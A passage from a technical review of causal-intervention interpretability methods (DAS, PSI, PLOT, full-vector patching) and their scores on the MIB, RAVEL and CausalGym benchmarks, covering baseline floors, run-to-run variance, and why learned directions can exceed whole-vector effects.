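The size of the swap doesn't alone explain how well the methods transfer the answer letter. Both methods swap half of the hidden vector for this variable, but swapping a random half transfers the letter in fewer than a fifth of the cases. PSI does best on ARC Easy, where it leads DAS by 6 to 9 points in three of the four comparisons and trails by 5 points in the fourth.

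PSI is weakest on cities, where it trails DAS on all six combinations of attribute and model. For the continent in Llama, it scores only two points above the random subspace. Muratore and Mathis attribute this to the training targets. The target list for cities contains every country, continent and language in the data, and the model spreads its probability widely over them. For the continent, the model's top choice is correct on only 44% of prompts.

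PSI's leads over the published DAS scores partly reflect more training and a larger choice of prompt pairs. Muratore and Mathis retrained DAS at one site, the last token at layer 17 of Gemma on MCQA position, with the same number of updates and training examples as PSI. DAS then scored about the same as PSI, averaging 91.7 over three training runs, while three versions of PSI averaged 89.0, 90.2 and 92.0.

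They also tested how much the carefully built pairs contribute to the score. Shuffling which counterfactual went with which base prompt lowered the score by 0.1 points when the targets came from the model and by 1.3 when they came from the high-level causal model. Drawing the counterfactuals from a much smaller set of prompts lowered it by another 5.6 points. For this variable, the variety of counterfactual prompts seems to matter more than how they are paired.

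### What the position feature carries

IIA alone doesn't show whether a subspace holds the position of the right option or something closer to the finished answer. Muratore and Mathis therefore checked the model's output after the swap on pairs where both the position and the letters change. With DAS, the model gave the base prompt's letter at the counterfactual's position 77% of the time and the counterfactual's own letter 5% of the time, so swapping the DAS subspace does not just copy the answer. When the whole vector was copied, the rates were 46% and 14%.

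They then replaced the option letters with lowercase letters or digits without retraining the subspaces. With lowercase letters in both prompts, the swap worked every time. It also worked on at least 92% of pairs when only the counterfactual prompt had digits, but on fewer than half when only the base prompt did. The model answers 95% of questions with digits correctly, so it must use the position in some other way there or rely on more than this subspace. PSI and DAS gave similar results in these tests. The subspace seems to hold the position in a general form, but the model doesn't use it equally in every format.

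MIB keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly, so its score also doesn't measure how well a subspace reproduces the model's mistakes. On ordinary ARC Easy questions, Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on the correct answers and another on Gemma's own probabilities. They tested both on 111 pairs where Gemma had answered the counterfactual question wrongly. After the swap, Gemma reproduced that wrong answer on the base prompt 72% of the time with the first subspace and 86% with the second. The first scored slightly higher on MIB, at 71.5 against 70.0.

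### How large a lead has to be

Most of the PSI results, like the published baselines, come from a single training run. Muratore and Mathis repeated the run three times at one site, again layer 17 of Gemma on MCQA position, and found a spread of 0.9 points. The test there has 122 pairs, so each pair changes the score by about 0.8 points.

If 0.9 is the typical standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a lead at one site should be at least 2.5 points before one can rule out luck in training. For Qwen on the same variable, standard deviations over three runs reached 3.0 in some settings, which would raise the threshold to about 8 points. These thresholds are approximate because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

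The choice of test questions is another source of error. If two methods get different results on 10% of the 122 pairs, one would need to lead by nearly 6 points to be expected to stay ahead on new questions of the same kind. If they differ on 5%, a lead of about 4 points would be enough.

Averaging over layers reduces the first kind of error, because the methods train separately at each layer. It helps much less with the second, because every layer uses the same test questions. The best-layer score has the further problem that it picks the highest of many noisy results. (Muratore and Mathis also list three token positions for MCQA where Mueller and colleagues describe two, which gives chance a little more room.)

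By this standard, the MCQA results on Gemma don't show whether DAS or PSI is better, and the 4-point gains in the shared task are borderline. DAS's 11-point lead over a plain mask on the same letter variable in Gemma is much more reliable, as are the larger differences on ARC Easy, which has a much larger test set.

Repeating a whole experiment can also change a result by more than these estimates suggest. On IOI, where scores are errors and lower is better, the published DAS score for the subject's name is 2.08, the best of all the baselines. When Muratore and Mathis ran DAS through the same evaluator, they got 2.93, worse than the published scores for every other baseline on that variable. For the subject's position, their 2.27 was close to the published 2.20. Their whole project, including 1,188 training runs for the main results, took about 200 GPU-hours, so repeating the small tasks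 with several seeds would be practical.

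## Reference scores: doing nothing and full-vector patching

Repeated runs show how large one method's lead over another has to be to be meaningful. To judge a single score, researchers also need reference points. They can get these from two interventions that require no training: leaving the model unchanged and copying the entire hidden vector.

### What doing nothing scores

An intervention that changes nothing still passes every pair whose expected output is the ordinary answer to the base prompt. The share of such pairs depends on how each suite builds its data, so the do-nothing scores below are calculated from the published definitions, not taken from reported results.

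On RAVEL, doing nothing leaves the other attributes alone and never changes the target, so Iso is 100, Cause is 0, and the Disentangle score is 50. However, Llama2-7B answers only about 95% of the prompts correctly, and a wrong answer also fails the Iso test, which could lower the score to about 47.7. If both cities in a pair were in Europe, doing nothing would pass the Cause test for the continent, which would raise the score.

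Huang and colleagues don't say whether they excluded pairs that share a value, but their detailed scores suggest that they did. Physical objects have only four possible sizes, so at least a quarter of random pairs would share one. On new objects, the DBM mask for size leaves the other attributes unchanged 98% of the time and has a Cause score of 2, which gives it a Disentangle score of exactly 50. If same-size pairs counted, a mask that changes so little should have a Cause score of about 25. The mask for a laureate's birth year also does almost nothing (Cause 0.3, Iso 98.6) and has a Disentangle score of about 49.5, so the floor seems to be very close to 50.

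Four of RAVEL's baselines score below 50 on new entities. Four also score below 50 on new templates, but there the group includes DBM, which is just under 50, instead of the adversarial probe. DAS is the only method that scores above 50 for all five entity types on new entities, and MDAS is the only one that does so on new templates. The highest overall score is 65.6, for MDAS on new templates, which is 31% of the way from 50 to 100.

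A method that often changes the target attribute can still score below 50. PCA changes it in about half of the pairs, but disturbs the other attributes so often that it scores lower than leaving the model alone. Full-vector patching scores 40.5 on new entities, so its Cause and Iso add up to 81. Copying the whole vector therefore changes the target attribute in at most 81% of pairs on average.

MIB drops the pairs that the model gets wrong, which makes its floors easier to calculate:

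- **Cities:** Half of the base prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same, so the floor is 50, plus whatever comes from pairs that share a value.
- **Position of the right option:** The expected output stays the same only when the counterfactual changes just the letters. This is one of three kinds of pair, so the floor is a third.
- **Answer letter:** The expected output is always the counterfactual's own answer, so the floor is about 0.
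- **Carry:** The ones digits of two random numbers produce a carry 45% of the time, so two random sums have the same carry in 50.5% of pairs. If half of all pairs are random and the other half always flip the carry, the floor is about 25.

The figures for the position and the carry assume that each kind of pair has equal weight. Filtering can make the numbers of pairs unequal, because models get more questions wrong when the letters are random. If MIB pooled all the surviving pairs, the floor for the position would be about 29 for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. But its leaderboard averages over the kinds of counterfactual. The random subspaces that Muratore and Mathis tested scored 33 on the position and 26 on the carry, close to the equal-weight floors.

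The table compares the floors with the published DAS scores, averaged over layers. The "share of the gap" is the fraction of the distance from the floor to 100 that DAS covers.

| Variable | Floor | DAS, Gemma-2 | Share of the gap | DAS, Llama-3.1 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy letter | 0 | 88 | 88% | 88 | 88% |
| ARC Easy position | 33 | 76 | 64% | 74 | 61% |
| Carry | 25 | 31 | 8% | 54 | 39% |
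| Language | 50 | 62 | 24% | 63 | 26% |
| Country | 50 | 57 | 14% | 58 | 16% |

The raw scores for the country and the carry in Llama differ by only 4 points, but DAS closes more than twice as much of the gap for the carry. In Gemma, a carry score of 31 is little better than no intervention.

On IOI, where lower errors are better, the fitted formula predicts that doing nothing has an error of 10.86 for the position and 1.26 for the name, plus the variance of the model's ordinary logit difference across prompts. DAS's published error for the position, 2.20, is far lower. Its error for the name, 2.08, is an improvement only if the standard deviation of that logit difference is above about 0.9. Publishing the unaltered model's error for the name would show whether DAS improves on it.

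### Scoring the two kinds of pair separately

A single average can't distinguish a swap that does too little from one that does too much. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) argue in *PLOT* for reporting two accuracies. Sensitivity is the accuracy on pairs where the prompts differ in the variable's value, such as 17+25 and 30+47 for the carry. Invariance is the accuracy on pairs where the value is the same, such as 27+64 and 42+29. Doing nothing scores 0 on sensitivity and 100 on invariance, so Chang and colleagues warn that a method that has learned nothing can get a high average if many test pairs are invariant.

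RAVEL's Cause and Iso scores already separate changes that should happen from changes that shouldn't. But Iso covers questions about other attributes, while invariance measures whether the swap leaves the answer unchanged when the variable has the same value in both prompts.

PLOT itself is a method for finding sites cheaply. A full DAS search trains a new subspace at every layer for every number of directions. PLOT compares all the candidate sites at once, without training any directions:

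1. For each pair of prompts, it records how setting the variable changes the output of the high-level causal model. It also records how swapping each candidate site changes the language model's output. Combining these effects over many pairs gives each variable and each site a list of numbers, its signature.
2. It matches variables to sites with similar signatures by optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost.
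3. For each variable, it takes the best-matched sites and swaps them together. It uses separate calibration pairs to choose how many sites to include and how strong the intervention should be.

With *m* variables and *n* sites, whose signatures are *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ, the matching step minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,\lVert u_i - v_j\rVert^2, \qquad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{m}, \qquad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{n},$$

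plus a penalty that spreads the weights out and makes the problem quick to solve. Suppose two variables have signatures (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three sites have (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8) and (0, 0). The first two sites are obvious matches, and swapping the third has no effect. But the constraints require every site to receive a third of the total weight, so each variable has to send a third of its own weight to the useless site.

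This becomes a serious problem with 2 variables and 26 layers. For the position of the correct option in Gemma-2, standard optimal transport selected layer 6 in all five runs, and swapping that layer never produced the expected output. Chang and colleagues therefore use a version that allows unmatched sites. It selected layer 17 or 19, where swapping the whole vector at the last token worked on 69% to 78% of the calibration pairs.

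They first tested PLOT on two small networks. On the puzzle about two pairs of objects, PLOT averaged 99.3% in 4 seconds and DAS 99.7% in 184 seconds, with sensitivity and invariance at 99% or more for both methods. The other network adds two 4-bit binary numbers one digit at a time, so any information about a carry has to pass through its hidden state. DAS found the three internal carries with an accuracy of 99.1% in 55 seconds. The best version of PLOT reached 93.6% in 20 seconds. Using PLOT to choose the time step and DAS to learn the subspace matched full DAS in 15 seconds. (Sensitivity and invariance have equal weight here, so doing nothing would score 50%.)

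The next table gives their results for MIB's questions about colours in Gemma-2, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Run time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 92.2 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 510 |
| DAS at the layers chosen by PLOT | 88.1 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 25 |
| PLOT with principal components | 76.4 | 95.8 | 86.1 | 68 |
| DBM over principal components | 77.0 | 94.4 | 85.7 | 15 |
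| DBM over SAE features | 71.3 | 79.9 | 75.6 | 15 |
| DBM over raw coordinates | 78.8 | 66.1 | 72.5 | 14 |

PLOT makes DAS about 20 times faster by cutting the number of training runs from 520 to 20. This loses 2 points, which is no more than the variation between runs. PLOT is less impressive on its own, because a mask over principal components scores within half a point of it in less than a quarter of the time.

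Chang and colleagues argue for two scores but tested only sensitivity on this task. Doing nothing would score 0 for the position here and a third in MIB, so their 92.2 isn't directly comparable to MIB's 77. They also require the model's top token to be exactly the expected letter, whereas they say MIB accepts any continuation that contains the letter after a space.

When PLOT swaps five equally weighted sites, a strength setting of 5 gives each site its full counterfactual value, as in an ordinary swap. But the search on this task allowed strengths up to 30 with at most five sites, so PLOT could move features at least six times as far as the counterfactual prompt does. Moving them that far can change the output more than the variable's real value would.

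### How a part can do more than the whole

In these experiments, copying the whole vector at layer 24 transferred the letter on 97% to 99% of the calibration pairs, a higher rate than DAS reached on the test pairs. For the position, DAS did better than copying the whole vector, which is plausible because the whole vector also carries the counterfactual's letter.

CausalGym has no such conflict, because the expected output is always the counterfactual prompt's own answer. Even so, copying everything at a site is not always the most effective swap. When Tanyel and Ayvaz divided CausalGym's published scores by those of full-vector patching, DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high, depending on the model's size. These scores are logarithms, so if full-vector patching multiplies the odds by 100, a method that scores 2.5 times as high multiplies them by 100,000.

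For example, suppose the hidden vector has two entries and the counterfactual prompt changes it by Δ = (1, 2). Suppose also that the gradient of the log odds is *w* = (3, −1), so the log odds rise by 3 for each unit added to the first entry and fall by 1 for each unit added to the second.

| What the intervention swaps | Change in the hidden vector | Change in the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | (1, 0) | 3 |
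| Second entry | (0, 2) | −2 |
| Whole vector | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Coordinate along (0.92, 0.38) | (1.56, 0.65) | 4.04 |
| Coordinate along (−0.38, 0.92) | (−0.56, 1.35) | −3.04 |

The first entry alone has three times the effect of the whole vector, because swapping the second entry as well takes away 2 of the 3 points. The same holds for any complete set of perpendicular directions *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ:

$$\sum_j (w\cdot d_j)(d_j\cdot\Delta) = w\cdot\Delta.$$

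Each term on the left is the effect of swapping one coordinate, and the right side is the effect of swapping them all. One coordinate's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the other effects add up to a negative number. The formula is a first-order approximation, which treats the gradient as constant over the change.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also derive the largest effect that a single direction can have:

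$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big).$$

In the example this is 4.04, and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between the gradient and the change. Swapping along this direction moves the first entry, which raises the log odds, by 1.56, overshooting the change of 1 that the counterfactual prompt produces. Swapping along the change itself gives exactly 1, the effect of the whole vector. This fits how the difference in means behaves, since it estimates the average change between the two classes of prompt.

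How much a single direction's effect can exceed that of the whole vector depends on the angle between the gradient and the change. In the example, this angle is about 82 degrees. On real tasks with two fixed answers, the median angle at the final hidden vector was about 80 degrees, which allows a single direction to have roughly 3.3 times the effect of the whole vector. The angle, computed before any directions were trained, predicted the largest effect to within about 2% to 6%, depending on the model.

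The arithmetic doesn't prove that an effect larger than the whole vector's is spurious. The part worth 3 could be the subject's number, and the part worth −2 could be some other property of the noun that favours the other verb. A method that isolated the number would then rightly score higher than patching the whole vector. This is possible with CausalGym's agreement pairs, because they can change the noun as well as its number, as in "senators" to "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore built pairs that changed only the number. The excess remained about the same, and changing only the noun had no effect on average. These results rule out the noun's meaning as the cause of the excess, but not some other feature of plural forms.

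### Changing only the training objective

If DAS scores higher than full-vector patching because its training rewards a larger effect, training it with a different objective should remove the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks with 14 models ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first intervened on the last token's hidden vector after the final layer, where full-vector patching has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt.

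They trained one DAS direction for each of several objectives, using the same starting directions each time. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the median effect of swapping along the trained direction was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of swapping the whole vector, depending on the model. The other main objective penalized the squared difference between the effect of the swap and the effect of replacing the prompt, and it typically gave an effect within 3% of the whole vector's.

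Cross-entropy encourages overshooting because it is lowest when the expected word has a probability of 100%. If the real plural prompt gives "are" a probability of 80%, a swap that reproduces this still has a loss of 0.22. A direction that raises the probability to 99% has a lower loss, even though it no longer matches the plural prompt's output.

Testing on new pairs doesn't necessarily expose this. On RAVEL's test prompts, DAS scored higher than full-vector patching in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could. A push that works for every city also works for cities that weren't in the training data. But the excess often disappeared when the test pairs were constructed differently from the training pairs or used a different template.

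A single site inside the network usually carries only part of the effect of replacing the entire prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with full-vector patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six models of up to 1 billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 90% of these combinations. Its effect was still too large when it was trained to match the effect of replacing the entire prompt, because this target is too high for most sites. Training it to match the effect of full-vector patching *at the same site* removed most of the excess.

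In one of their examples, a review calls a movie sweet and says the writer cherished it. The model has to continue with "great" or "terrible". At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole vector produces 9% of the effect of replacing the prompt, while DAS produces 86%.

Nearly all of this excess comes from attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the swap with the later attention weights fixed at their values from the unaltered run, and the effect of DAS fell to about 9%. The learned direction had made the last token attend more to "cherished" than it would after an ordinary swap. Across all sites, fixing the attention weights removed 58% of DAS's total excess but only 10% of the effect of full-vector patching.

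### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers had already argued over whether effects like these are errors. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned that swapping a subspace can activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the output but doesn't respond to the given input.

The toy network Tanyel and Ayvaz describe has three hidden entries. The input changes the first and third, and the output is twice the second plus the third. When the input rises by 1, the hidden vector changes by (1, 0, 1) and the output rises by 1, entirely through the third entry. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, instead changes the hidden vector by (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output again rises by 1, but through the second entry, which the input never changes, so the intervention gives the right answer through a path the network doesn't use.

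Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that such effects can still be meaningful. They read well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". On this view, an intervention can be informative because it shows how parts of the network *could* affect the output, even if the network doesn't use them that way on ordinary prompts.

Comparing a direction's effect with the whole vector's shows how much of an effect an ordinary swap can produce at the site, but not whether the direction represents the variable. In the toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole vector, so a test based on size would miss it. In Makelov and colleagues' IOI results, swapping a misleading direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the logit difference by 47%, although swapping that layer's entire output didn't reduce it at all. But a direction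 in the residual stream that they considered faithful also had a larger effect than its whole vector, 141% compared with 124%.

Makelov and colleagues have the stronger case about where a model stores a variable it uses, because an effect through an unused path doesn't show where that variable is. Wu and colleagues' reading is more useful for understanding how the model could be steered.

### The CausalGym ranking beside full-vector patching

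The mixed-up token positions in CausalGym's released code affect this comparison. They make no difference on ten of the tasks, where both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the point of intervention. On the other 19, the intervention reads the wrong token for 12% to 100% of the training pairs, depending on the task. In one pair, it reads padding after the end of the sentence instead of a word.

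The correction changes how the simpler methods compare. The table shows median scores from Tanyel and Ayvaz's corrected re-run, which covered the five Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Scores are given as multiples of the full-vector patching score, with ranges across model sizes.

| Method | Corrected code, 19 affected tasks |
|---|---|
| DAS | 1.9–3.7 |
| Linear probe | 0.96–1.00 |
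| Difference in means | 0.96–0.98 |
| PCA and *k*-means | 0.12–0.36 |

The difference in means scored only 0.58 to 0.78 with the faulty code. With the corrected code, it and the probe score almost as high as full-vector patching, so each finds a single direction that has nearly the same effect as swapping the full vector. DAS still ranks first because its effect is much larger than that of full-vector patching.

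DAS scores higher than full-vector patching even when both intervene at the same regions. CausalGym lets each method use its own best region at every layer, so DAS could have gained its lead by finding better regions. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this by rebuilding the maps in six models, and found that full-vector patching did about as well at the regions where DAS scored highest as at its own best regions. In CausalGym's control tests, DAS was more selective than full-vector patching on the median task only for the two smallest of the nine models.

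The rebuilt maps also show that the excess can distort conclusions about location. In the task on "any", the 1-billion-parameter model moves the information about negation away from the first word after layer 3, but DAS's best region stays at that word through layer 8. From layer 6 on, intervening there with DAS has a larger effect than replacing the whole prompt, while full-vector patching produces at most 6% of that effect. A researcher who relied only on DAS would conclude that the model still uses the first word in those layers.

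### What accuracy scores hide

RAVEL and most of MIB count matching answers, so a swap that raises the odds of the expected word to 1,000 to 1 scores no higher than one that raises them to 4 to 1. This makes the excess harder to see, but the excess can still raise a score. If full-vector patching leaves the odds of the expected word at 1 to 2 on some pairs, a method with a stronger effect can raise them enough for those pairs to count as matches.

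Tanyel and Ayvaz measured accuracy as how often each intervention made the counterfactual's answer more likely than the base prompt's. At the final hidden vector, the models' median accuracies ranged from 96% to 100% for DAS with cross-entropy, 93% to 97% for full-vector patching, and 86% to 94% for DAS with the squared-error objective. Cross-entropy would therefore rank first on an accuracy benchmark, although the squared-error objective reproduces the size of the model's own response more closely.

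DAS had a larger effect there than patching the whole vector in 1,103 cases (combinations of task and model). DAS was significantly more accurate in about half of them. In 317 of them, both interventions were right on every test pair, so the difference in effect couldn't show up in accuracy.

The pairs whose answers should stay unchanged give RAVEL and MIB some protection. In the cities task, for example, pushing harder towards the counterfactual's language doesn't help with a question about the continent, and may make that answer worse. But the same pairs make full-vector patching unusable as a reference for the combined score. Comparing each method's Cause score with full-vector patching at the same site, and reporting Iso separately, would be more informative.

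MIB has no such pairs to guard against this problem for the answer letter. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the same concern about featurizers that score higher than DAS, such as those in the 2025 contest. These featurizers may locate the variable better, or they may just push the output further.

### A reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report every learned effect beside that of full-vector patching at the same site:

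1. Measure full-vector patching at the site, both alone and as an addition to a swap at one other region in the same layer. Choose the larger effect on the training pairs and report it for the test pairs.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If only the learned direction has a clear effect, don't conclude that the model uses the site.

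They also recommend repeating the intervention with the later attention weights held fixed. The whole check requires no training and at most five patched runs of the model per test pair. The table shows the results for the movie review, with each effect given as a percentage of the effect of replacing the prompt.

| Site | DAS | Full-vector patching | DAS with attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
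| "sweet", layer 2 | 31 | 50 | 30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 53 | 54 | 44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 86 | 10 | 9 |
| "I", layer 16 | 5 | About 0 | 1 |
| Last token, after the final layer | 298 | 100 | 298 |

On DAS alone, "cherished" in layer 10 looks like a more important site than "sweet" in layer 8. Full-vector patching reverses their order.

Each number in the check needs an interval. In one published result, a direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4B scored 109.8% at a site where copying the whole vector gives exactly 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained the direction from three starting points, the average was 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%. That interval includes 100%, so the excess could be due to chance.

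The reference can also be too low. It includes at most one other region, so it misses information that the model spreads over three or more regions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only single directions inside the network, while MIB's DAS swaps 16 to 2,048 directions. They found an excess with up to 64 directions at the final hidden vector, but nobody has yet measured how much of MIB's scores comes from this excess.
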